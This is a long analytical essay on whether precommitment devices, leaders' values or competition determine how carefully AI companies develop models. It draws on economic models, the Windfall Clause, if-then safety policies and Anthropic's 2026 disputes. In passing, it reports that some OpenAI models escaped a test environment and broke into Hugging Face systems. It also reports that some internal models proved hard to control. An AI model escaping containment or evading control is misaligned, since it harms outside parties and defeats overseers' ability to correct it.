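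After 1688 the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and Parliament represented people with wealth to lose. Kings could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on each new long-term loan. The Bank of England, which began in 1694, handled the government's loan accounts and would have had to stop payments if the government stopped paying the Bank. Parliament's supporters had also removed two kings within living memory, so the threat to remove a third was believable. In return, Parliament gave William enough tax revenue to fight a major war against France.

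North and Weingast argue that Parliament's motives were no nobler than the king's. But only the Crown could propose spending and only Parliament could approve it, so neither could easily take public money for itself. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697.

The war also greatly increased the government's need to borrow, so the debt did not rise only because lenders trusted it more. The economists Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh later found that the government's borrowing costs stayed high for decades after the revolution. Lenders' confidence probably grew more slowly than the debt figures suggest. Still, the case fits the formula well, because the new arrangement made default harder to get away with and gave people who would have lost from any change a veto over it.

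### The devices compared

Companies can choose from several devices, which affect different parts of the formula.

| Device | Who can undo it | Who can enforce it | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter lock: a clause in the company's founding document that needs a special vote to change | The directors and shareholders whose votes it requires | Usually shareholders, through the courts | Raises *A* if some of the voters want to keep the clause |
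| Control rights held by people with no financial stake | Anyone who can remove those people or reduce their powers | The holders, by voting or using a veto | Raises *A* |
| Bond: money the company forfeits if it breaks the promise | The company and the holder of the money, if they agree | The holder of the money | Raises *L* |
| Contract | The parties, if they all agree | The other party, through a court or arbitrator | Raises *L* and *A* |
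| Outside verification | The company, if it can end the verifier's access | Nobody directly, though publicity may lead others to act | Raises *q* |
| Law | The legislature, or a court that strikes it down | Regulators, prosecutors and sometimes injured people | Can raise *q*, *L* and *A*, and lower *G* by restraining rivals |

Most precommitment devices are weak on their own. Inspections do little to deter cheating if nobody punishes it, and a large bond does little if nobody can tell whether the company broke its word. If a company had a 30% chance of losing its bond for cheating, the bond would have to be about $1.7 billion to deter it from a $500 million gain, and few companies would want to tie up that much money.

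Schelling's own example also shows a weakness in bonds and contracts. The seller of the house can find the third party and offer a small sum to cancel the bet. The third party should accept, because otherwise the seller will just sell the house for $16,000 and the third party will get nothing. So a commitment to one outsider holds only as long as that outsider refuses to make a deal. Schelling's remedy is to bet with many people, so that reaching and paying them all costs too much.

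Charter locks and special control rights change who makes a decision, without requiring a court to judge whether the company has behaved safely. This helps when nobody can write down the right decision in advance, but it depends on the people with the vote being willing to use it. Law is the only device in the table that normally restrains competitors as well, but the company may lobby the government that controls the law.

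### The Windfall Clause

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed the Windfall Clause in 2020. An AI company that signed it would promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could explain them. The clause was meant to spread the benefits of advanced AI beyond the shareholders of whichever company developed it first.

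The sample schedule works like income tax, with bands set as percentages of world economic output. A company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent of those between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything above that. If world output were a round $100 trillion, a company with annual profits of $2 trillion would owe nothing on the first $100 billion, $9 billion on the next $900 billion and $200 billion on the last trillion. It would give away $209 billion in total and keep nearly $1.8 trillion.

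A company might agree to this because it is very unlikely to have to pay. When it signs, it doesn't know whether any company will earn such profits, let alone whether it will. Signing may also bring it immediate goodwill from the public, its staff and governments. O'Keefe and colleagues argued that the law in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, would allow directors to sign, because courts have accepted corporate giving that plausibly benefits the company. The promise would be a legal contract, so someone could sue if the company refused to pay.

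The clause's one great advantage over a safety promise is that accountants can measure profits, but its enforcement is less convincing. In the example, the company would gain $209 billion a year by refusing to pay. If a court could only order it to pay what it already owed, *L* would equal *G*, and the expected punishment would be smaller than the gain unless punishment was certain. Extra damages or public anger could make up the difference. But a company that earned 2 percent of world output would have unusual power to fight a case or influence the government. It might also persuade the recipient to settle for less, or move its profits to a business that never signed.

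A company can easily sign the clause because it gives up very little today, but this is also a reason to doubt the clause. The company would make nearly all of the sacrifice later, when it is richest and hardest to discipline.

### If-then commitments as first proposed

The original if-then proposal tried to use precommitment for safety. In September 2023 ARC Evals, a research group later renamed METR, described what it thought a responsible scaling policy should contain. A developer would state its current safeguards and which dangerous abilities they couldn't handle, then test its models for early signs of those abilities. If a model went past the limit and safeguards couldn't be improved quickly enough, the developer would pause. It would also let outsiders check that it was following the policy, and would not change the policy hastily or secretly.

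Holden Karnofsky set out the general idea most fully in a 2024 paper on if-then commitments for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Under one such commitment, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the company would need reliable ways to stop users from getting that help and thieves from copying the model.

Part of the appeal of these commitments was that people could agree to them while disagreeing about when dangerous models would arrive. Someone who thought such models were decades away could sign because they expected to give up nothing, and someone who expected them within two years could sign so that the safeguards would be ready in time. Karnofsky also hoped that voluntary commitments would let companies work out the details in practice, and that governments could later turn the good ones into regulation.

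Some features of the proposal follow Schelling's advice, whether or not anyone intended it. He argued that a commitment should depend on visible acts and leave little room for judgement, even if this means choosing somewhat arbitrary limits. A promise to pause when a model passes a certain test is much easier to check than a promise to develop AI responsibly. He also thought a series of small penalties was more believable than one enormous penalty at a critical point. Safeguards that tighten in steps fit this advice, but the pause doesn't, since it could put the whole company at risk at once.

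The proposal is weaker on the rest of the formula. The company would usually run the tests itself, or choose who ran them, which limits *q*. If it broke the promise, it would lose mainly its reputation. ARC Evals saw the danger of easy amendments, but requiring changes to be slow and public adds only embarrassment and delay to *A*, and gives no one outside the company the power to refuse them. If-then commitments were therefore a good way to specify what a company should do, but they needed some other device to make the company do it. Supporters who saw them as a first draft of regulation could accept this, but anyone who expected them to hold a company back in a fierce race had less reason for confidence.

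### Who keeps the key

The most common objection is that the people who set up a precommitment usually keep the power to undo it. Founders choose the trustees, write the rules for replacing them and decide how those rules can be amended. Even national constitutions have this problem. The German and Romanian constitutions list principles that no amendment may touch, but Elster notes that neither list includes the clause it appears in, which leaves that clause open to amendment.

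Defenders of precommitment reply that no one should be able to undo a commitment alone. Schelling's many bettors and England's division of power between Crown and Parliament both rely on this. But requiring more people's consent helps only if they want different things. Suppose a change to the charter would gain a company $500 million, and getting it through the board costs $50 million in legal fees and bad publicity. If shareholders must also approve, *A* hardly changes, because they share the gain. If the change also needs the consent of trustees who receive none of the money and care about the purpose, the company has to persuade them that the change is right, which it may be unable to do however much it spends.

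The trustees' independence matters more than their number, because founders who can dismiss the trustees can still undo the commitment. A division of power can also fade without anyone abolishing it. North and Weingast note that the Crown grew weaker in the later eighteenth century, which weakened one of the checks on Parliament.

A lock can also be too strong. It blocks good changes as well as bad ones, and people who can't change a rule may abandon the institution instead. Alexis de Tocqueville, who helped draft the French constitution of 1848, thought it safer to make orderly change easy than to try to make a form of government eternal. He compared the French to lunatics whom it is better not to tie up, in case the restraint enrages them. In a company, managers and staff who can't change the charter can leave and start again elsewhere. This is expensive because they lose the company's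 models, computing contracts and name. But the possibility of leaving still puts a limit on *A* that no charter can raise, and the limit is lowest where a rival or investor is ready to take in the whole team.

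## The view that leaders' intentions and culture still decide

People who trust leaders and culture more than rules point out that anyone writing a rule to bind a company has to guess what it will face years later, and that guesses about AI go out of date quickly. They accept that money and rivals put pressure on a company. But they think good people need room to respond to facts nobody foresaw, and that a company with enough such people will sometimes give up a great deal when no rule forces it to.

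### How much discretion to leave

A strict ban on inflation would solve the inflation problem that Kydland and Prescott described, but it would also stop the government from helping when, say, an oil shortage throws people out of work. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, suggested appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. The banker keeps some freedom to respond to shocks, and otherwise the banker's own preferences keep inflation low.

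A simplified example with invented numbers shows the gains and losses from this. Suppose the public dislikes inflation and swings in employment equally, so that inflation has a weight of 1, and that a banker who shared these tastes would be tempted into inflation averaging 2 percent a year. A banker who gives inflation a weight of *w* produces an average of 2/*w* percent. When a shock hits, this banker lets a share *w*/(1 + *w*) of it fall on employment and the rest on prices. The loss in the table is average squared inflation plus the average squared swing in employment, and lower is better.

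| Banker's weight on inflation | Average inflation | Employment lost in a 4% shock | Loss if typical shocks are 2% | Loss if typical shocks are 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as the public) | 2% | 2% | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 0.7% | 3% | 2.9 | 10.4 |
| Unlimited (never allows inflation) | 0% | 4% | 4.0 | 16.0 |

A central banker who never allows inflation does better than an ordinary one when shocks are small, but worse when they are large. The best weight to put on inflation is about 3.2 when shocks are small and 1.9 when they are large. Rogoff proved that, in general, the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation. The case for discretion therefore gets stronger as shocks grow relative to the temptation to inflate. AI companies face both large shocks and strong temptations, so two people can accept the theory and still disagree about how tightly to bind an AI company.

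Changing a central bank's target can sometimes work better than appointing a stricter banker. In *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, the economist Lars Svensson showed that a central bank with ordinary preferences can outperform Rogoff's banker if its inflation target is low enough to cancel the temptation to inflate. In the example, a banker given a target of −2 percent would produce zero inflation on average and still respond fully to shocks, for a loss of 2 or 8. The result is exact only if low employment in one year doesn't carry over into the next, and someone must know the size of the temptation in advance.

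The equivalent of Rogoff's banker at an AI company would be a chief executive who fears catastrophe more than the shareholders do and is secure enough in the job to act on that fear. But the public can check a central banker's performance against published inflation figures, and there is no published measure of how close a company came to a catastrophe that didn't happen. The leaders of AI companies also usually own a lot of stock, so they share the shareholders' financial interests.

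### The most safety per unit of cost

Holden Karnofsky argued for discretion inside an AI company in February 2026, when he explained why Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause. He wants to reduce risk as much as possible for a given amount of harm to the business. He says he does not value the business goals in themselves, but thinks that measures that burden the business for little benefit provoke a backlash and damage the credibility of safety work in general.

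Suppose one measure would cost $900 million and cut the chance of a catastrophe by three percentage points, while three smaller measures would cost $100 million each and cut it by two points each. Together, the smaller measures would reduce the risk by twice as much for a third of the money. A company that had promised the large measure in advance might never take the smaller ones.

Karnofsky's real example is security against hackers who work for governments. Anthropic's old policy seemed to require it once models became capable enough. The company's leaders thought this could well happen within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to build such defences in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it about as much. The think tank RAND had concluded that the highest level of security it described was not yet possible for anyone. Karnofsky thinks goals work best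 when they are ambitious but achievable, and that this one mostly encouraged people to argue about whether the requirement applied.

The evidence about danger has also been less clear than companies hoped when they wrote the early policies. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections because it could no longer show that the risk of its models helping someone make certain weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A rule requiring a company to stop at a danger threshold is hard to apply if the company can spend a year near that threshold without knowing whether it has crossed it.

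The argument's success depends largely on how much partial safety is worth. Karnofsky thinks it is worth a lot, and rejects the picture in which companies either become dramatically more careful or face near-certain disaster. For someone who accepts that picture, the three undemanding measures are worth little, and a company that prefers them is only choosing what is comfortable. Another difficulty is that the people who decide when a measure is too painful for the business are its own staff. Karnofsky agrees that a lone pause could be right in some circumstances, but he doubts that he could turn them into a reliable public rule. He has described them in a private document, which outsiders can't hold a company to because they haven't seen it.

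### The race to the top

Karnofsky now thinks that good practices start at companies whose employees really believe in them, and that other companies then copy what works. Dario Amodei has long presented this kind of copying as a reason for Anthropic to exist. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the race to the top as using "market-like forces" to spread responsible practices through the industry, rather than building safe AI before someone else builds the unsafe kind. Other developers can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and its published risk analyses help the public judge the whole industry.

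Hiring puts the most direct pressure on other companies. Amodei writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited came because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He reports that after a few candidates do this, other companies almost always become much more interested in X. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

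Only the first company to adopt X needs good intentions. Its rivals can copy X just to stop losing researchers, so the theory relies on incentives almost as heavily as sceptics of intentions do. This also suggests that rivals will copy X only if it costs them less than losing the researchers would. If a rival loses ten researchers a year over X, and each is worth $5 million to it, it should be willing to spend up to $50 million on X. It might publish a safety policy or fund a research team for that, but it would not delay a launch worth $500 million.

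Amodei's account is first-hand, but he doesn't say how many candidates passed on the message or what the rivals then changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the hiring effect but points out that candidates may praise X to seem a good fit for Anthropic. Rivals would then overestimate how much X matters to recruits. That would often still be useful, but once rivals caught on, the pressure would be weaker than it looks.

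A more serious objection, from Mowshowitz, is that Anthropic tries to pull its rivals towards safety by building some of the most powerful models in the world, which also pushes those rivals to build powerful models faster. Suppose that better practices cut the chance of a catastrophe from 10 to 8 percent, but that a slower race would have left time for research that cut it to 7 percent. The race to the top would then have worked just as Amodei says and still left everyone worse off than a slower race would have. Mowshowitz considers this a bad trade-off because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are badly inadequate.

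Amodei acknowledges "a real tension here". A leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but its lead also accelerates the field. He adds in a footnote that a company that is behind can still raise standards to some extent, which Mowshowitz takes as a reason not to lead. The disagreement is mainly about how fast the others would go without Anthropic. Amodei thinks several groups can build powerful AI in any case and that a halt is infeasible, although he now wants companies and governments to slow the pace and has proposed legislation to do so.

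He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz concludes from the record that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions.

### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's refusal to allow two military uses of Claude in early 2026 is probably the best-documented case of the company accepting such a cost. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts, most of which neither side disputed.

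American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms had always prohibited the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce these contractual limits and couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do.

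In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

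On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps a supplier's products out of sensitive government systems, or might use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March. The next morning, one of his under secretaries emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

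More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with fears or doubts about dealing with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if the full ban stood.

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. The California court suspended the government's actions in March, but in April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other law. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, this meant the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic and stop contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work, but other agencies could keep using it while the cases continued.

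On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied the company a fair hearing and misused a law about sabotage by adversaries. The court said the department could choose another supplier but could not punish Anthropic for its views.

The Washington court ruled the other way on 25 September, upholding the designation by two votes to one under a 2018 law that covers manipulation of a product by "any person". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but wrote that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic because the company refused an essential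 contract term, not because it favoured AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targets deceptive sabotage and that Anthropic had been open about its restrictions.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not yet decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. The designation under the 2018 law therefore still stands.

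Legal risk does little to explain the refusal, because the department was asking only for lawful uses and saying no led to two lawsuits. Anthropic's standing with business customers doesn't explain it well either, at least in the short run, since so many of them were alarmed. A reputation for keeping its word might be worth more later, but counting on that while opposing the US government was risky.

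Staff retention is a better rival explanation. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic, so industry researchers evidently cared about the issue. Anthropic's own staff may have cared even more, and Amodei could have lost some of them by giving in. He may also have expected a smaller penalty, since Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and the department clearly wanted a deal.

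Even so, Hegseth had told Amodei what the punishment would be, and Anthropic could have avoided a confrontation by rewriting its terms, as it had already done with most of the restrictions. No trustee, court or regulator made it keep the last two. This is good evidence that the values of a company's leaders and staff can decide what it does, even when the choice is expensive.

The refusal had less effect on what the military could do. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, while critics say its agreement leaves broad room for military use, including surveillance of Americans. The two companies responded differently to the same customer, as someone who thinks intentions matter would predict. But their situations also differed,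 because Anthropic's exclusion had just created an opening for OpenAI.

### Models the companies held back

Anthropic made another apparently costly choice on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations. It said the model was so much better at hacking than its predecessors that defenders needed time to secure their software first. A later review by the research group Epoch AI found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but a less certain practical gain in finding them. In June Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale with added safeguards.

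Restricting Mythos cost Anthropic about two months of wider sales, and the company supplied some of the security work free, but it also had plenty to gain. A major attack by someone using Mythos could have brought lawsuits and ruined Anthropic's reputation with the businesses that buy Claude. The restricted release also helped to repair relations with the government. Ten days after the announcement, Amodei and senior White House officials had what Anthropic called productive talks about working together on Mythos, although the administration was still fighting the company in court. A leader who cared only about money might well have made the same choice, so the episode is weaker evidence about intentions than the Pentagon dispute.

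In August OpenAI delayed its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. It also paused some other model work. Anthropic had just said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this "a bit of a script flip", since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public. If a company's culture settled such matters, one would have expected Anthropic to slow down instead, unless OpenAI's models were more dangerous at the time.

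Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, considered the pause a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, meaning ones that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. He also thought more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without it. The company had already lost its head of safety systems and several other senior people who worked on safety or ethics. OpenAI had another reason to be careful. In July, some of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a second incident shortly before a share sale would have been very expensive.

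The delay to Astra was short. By 2 September OpenAI had said it would soon release the model broadly and restrict only its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The same week, Anthropic updated its Fable and Mythos models to address complaints about cost, data sharing and excessive refusals. Business customers can evidently push a developer towards fewer safeguards as well as more.

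A developer that keeps its best model off the market gives up some sales but can still use the model to help build the next one. In August Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and for generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had no plans to sell the model and described it as part of its routine research.

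Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that by 24 November many employees no longer believed their employers' strongest models could be safely released, and that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said that executives had lost touch with how serious the danger was, and researchers feared that the executives would put profit first.

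The sources were anonymous, and their account is better evidence of what staff believe than of what executives will do. But it gives some reason to doubt that a company has one culture. According to Fortune (2026), a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic said in September that concern rose with seniority, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. If that is right, many of the people in charge are worried but keep building anyway.

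Because staff can threaten to leave, executives have an incentive to take their values into account. When a company holds back, an outsider can't easily tell whether its leaders acted on principle or merely needed to keep their researchers. The difference matters for predicting what the company will do next mainly if those researchers become easier to replace, which could happen as AI takes over more of their work.

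OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. It also said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Reserving the strongest models for internal use, one of the options under debate, would therefore leave part of the danger and much of the commercial benefit in place.

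## Whether competition punishes a careful developer

Amodei hopes that rivals will copy a careful company, while people who think only profit-maximisers can stay at the frontier expect rivals to overtake it. Since 2013, researchers have built mathematical models of AI races that help show when each outcome is likely. In most of these models, competition makes developers less careful, but the models differ in how much one developer can achieve by holding back alone.

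### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability *c* between 0 and some maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30 percent, whatever safety levels the other teams chose.

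A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, even their own. A team that cuts its precautions is more likely to win, but its AI is more dangerous if it does. With *n* teams, these two effects balance at

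*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

or at total safety if the formula gives more than 1. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them grows. It rises with μ, because a high μ means that skill mostly decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know their own capability, or everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

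| Teams and enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Full knowledge is dangerous because the leader can see how close the runner-up is. With an enmity of 1, a team that is 0.3 ahead can set its safety level no higher than 0.3, since the runner-up could otherwise win by dropping all precautions. The chance of disaster is then 70 percent.

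Extra teams don't always add danger. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. If μ is 4 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

Companies can't do much about μ, which depends on the technology, but they can reduce enmity by building trust or merging. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model to companies that have signed the Windfall Clause. The clause makes losing less bad, much as lower enmity would.

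### Racing for a prize that isn't worth having

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. In their model, each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of "doom". Doom hurts every firm, whoever causes it. If more firms share the same total resources, they put more of those resources into speed, so AGI is more dangerous when it comes.

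When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, all of them keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt a firm even if it stopped racing, so it may as well try to win.

Suppose the other firms have a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost this firm $100 billion. If it stays out, it expects to lose $30 billion. If it joins, the chance of catastrophe rises to 32 percent, but if there is no catastrophe, the firm has a one-in-four chance of winning $60 billion. It now expects to lose about $22 billion, so it joins.

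This could explain why some chief executives warn about AI while spending billions on it, and why they ask for rules that bind everyone. Another possible explanation is that they think the world is safer if their own company wins.

More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they make it safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many. Restricting computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a small industry.

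### Two firms and a penalty

A simpler example shows what happens when a commitment device binds only one company. Suppose companies A and B each choose between careful and fast development. The first number in each cell is A's gain and the second is B's.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| A is fast | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

Whatever B does, A gets 2 more by going fast, and the same is true for B. Both therefore go fast and get 3 each, although they would have got 6 each if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

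If both companies face a penalty of 3 for going fast, then going fast brings 5 against a careful rival and nothing against a fast one. Being careful is therefore the best choice for each company, whatever the other does.

If only A faces the penalty, perhaps because its founders wrote one into a contract, A is still careful. But B goes fast, because that gets it 8 instead of 6. A ends up with 1, less than the 3 it would have had without the penalty.

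A commitment device can work perfectly on a careful company, A, and still may not make the world safer. *Racing to the Precipice* assumes that the danger comes from whichever company wins. In that case, if the faster company nearly always wins, A's care hardly changes the risk. If each fast company adds its own danger, A's care does help, unless its rival B uses the customers and researchers A loses to go even faster. Anthropic made a version of this argument when it withdrew its promise to pause. OpenAI's military deal after Anthropic's exclusion may be an example of a rival gaining a customer that a careful company lost.

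A could do better by promising to be careful if B is careful and fast if B is fast. B then gets 6 for being careful and 3 for being fast, so it chooses to be careful. But once B is careful, A could gain 8 by breaking its promise, so A also needs a penalty for being fast when B is careful.

Each company must also be able to see what the other is doing. Suppose A notices B's speed with probability *d*, and B gets 8 whenever A doesn't notice. Speed is then worth 8 − 5*d* to B on average, so B is careful only if *d* is above 40 percent. Rivals may find it hard to judge the speed of a company that keeps its best models for internal use, as Anthropic did with Model 2.

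Some writers reject the numbers in examples like this. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* disputes the framing altogether, and *Against racing to AGI* argues that people who recommend racing underestimate its risks and overestimate what the winner would gain. Suppose a company expects to lose 3 on average from accidents caused by its own speed. That expected loss works exactly like the penalty, so the company will be careful even if nobody binds it. A leader who fears catastrophe may see the choice this way. But being careful protects the company only from its own accidents, so leaders who expect the danger to come mainly from rivals still have a reason to race.

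### How rivals respond

In the two-firm example, B goes fast whether or not A is careful. But in the Chicago model, a company that convincingly commits to moving more slowly leads its rivals to slow down too, and all of them may benefit. The results differ because firms in the Chicago model can choose how fast to go, so a rival can slow down a little without giving up the race.

The 2013 model can also produce this result. When two teams don't know their capabilities, and μ and *e* both equal 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If one team secretly switches to total safety, it wins only one race in eight, and the risk falls only to 44 percent. But if its rival knows about the switch and believes it will last, the rival can raise its safety level to about 0.82 and still win two races in three. The risk then falls to 12 percent. The careful team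 also benefits, because its chance of building a successful AI rises from 25 to 33 percent.

So the formal case against one-sided restraint is weaker than the simple example suggests, provided that rivals can see and trust the restraint, but it gets stronger as the number of labs grows. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares the commercial prize for winning with the rest of a lab's value, which the lab keeps as long as there is no catastrophe. When one of three labs slows down slightly, the other two also slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times the rest of a lab's value. With five labs, the prize must be worth more than fifteen times the rest. If the prize is smaller, the rivals speed up. Gan finds that even when rivals slow down, one lab's restraint reduces risk much less than a rule that binds every lab.

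These models assume that companies calculate correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people actually behave by having 338 participants play companies in two-player online races. In each round, safe development moved a player forward one step, while unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and earned more immediately. The player further ahead at the end won a prize, but a winner who had made unsafe choices could suffer a setback and lose everything. The maximum probability of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game.

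The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. People were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. Looking at the data afterwards, the researchers found that people mostly reacted to their rival. When players were level with their rival and had just played safe, the odds that they would make an unsafe move next were nearly twice as high if the rival had just made one. Winners also tended to have made more unsafe choices than losers.

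This fits the idea that carelessness spreads and that visible care can too. But the result needs a new test, because the researchers found it only after their original predictions had failed. The game also had no shared catastrophe, and two unsafe players earned more per round than two safe ones. It is therefore weak evidence about whether companies would cooperate to avoid a disaster that would hurt them all.

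### How much the winner takes

Competition hurts a careful developer most when a short delay can lose it the whole market. In a model with three labs, Gan varies how much of the market a lab can lose through delay. The calculation borrows a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which labs racing at full speed have a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. It covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

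| Effect of a one-year lead on a lab's odds against a rival | Computing power spent on making models more capable | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Multiplies them by 1.6 | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Multiplies them by 2.5 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Multiplies them by 6 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

If all three labs had to follow the pace best for them jointly, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 percent. These percentages depend heavily on the borrowed scenario and are not forecasts. Comparing the rows is more useful, because it suggests that labs might become much more careful if a head start mattered only somewhat less.

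Nobody knows how much a head start is worth in AI. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) lists several reasons to think it is worth a lot: early users supply data that improves the model, customers find it hard to switch, and a lab with a better model can use it to build the next one. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that latecomers have advantages too, since they can learn from the leader's research and wait until the market and the regulations are clearer. OpenAI had an early lead with ChatGPT, but Anthropic still became a trillion-dollar rival. This is some evidence that the market has not been winner-takes-all so far, although the last stage of the race could be different.

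Even a modest advantage can cause a premature release. In a simplified version of the model by Choi and colleagues, two companies each have a product with an independent 20 percent chance of being unsafe. Each can release its product now or spend a period on testing that would reveal any problem. A safe product earns $1 billion per period if it has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs its maker $4.5 billion. Releasing without testing therefore loses $100 million on average in the first period.

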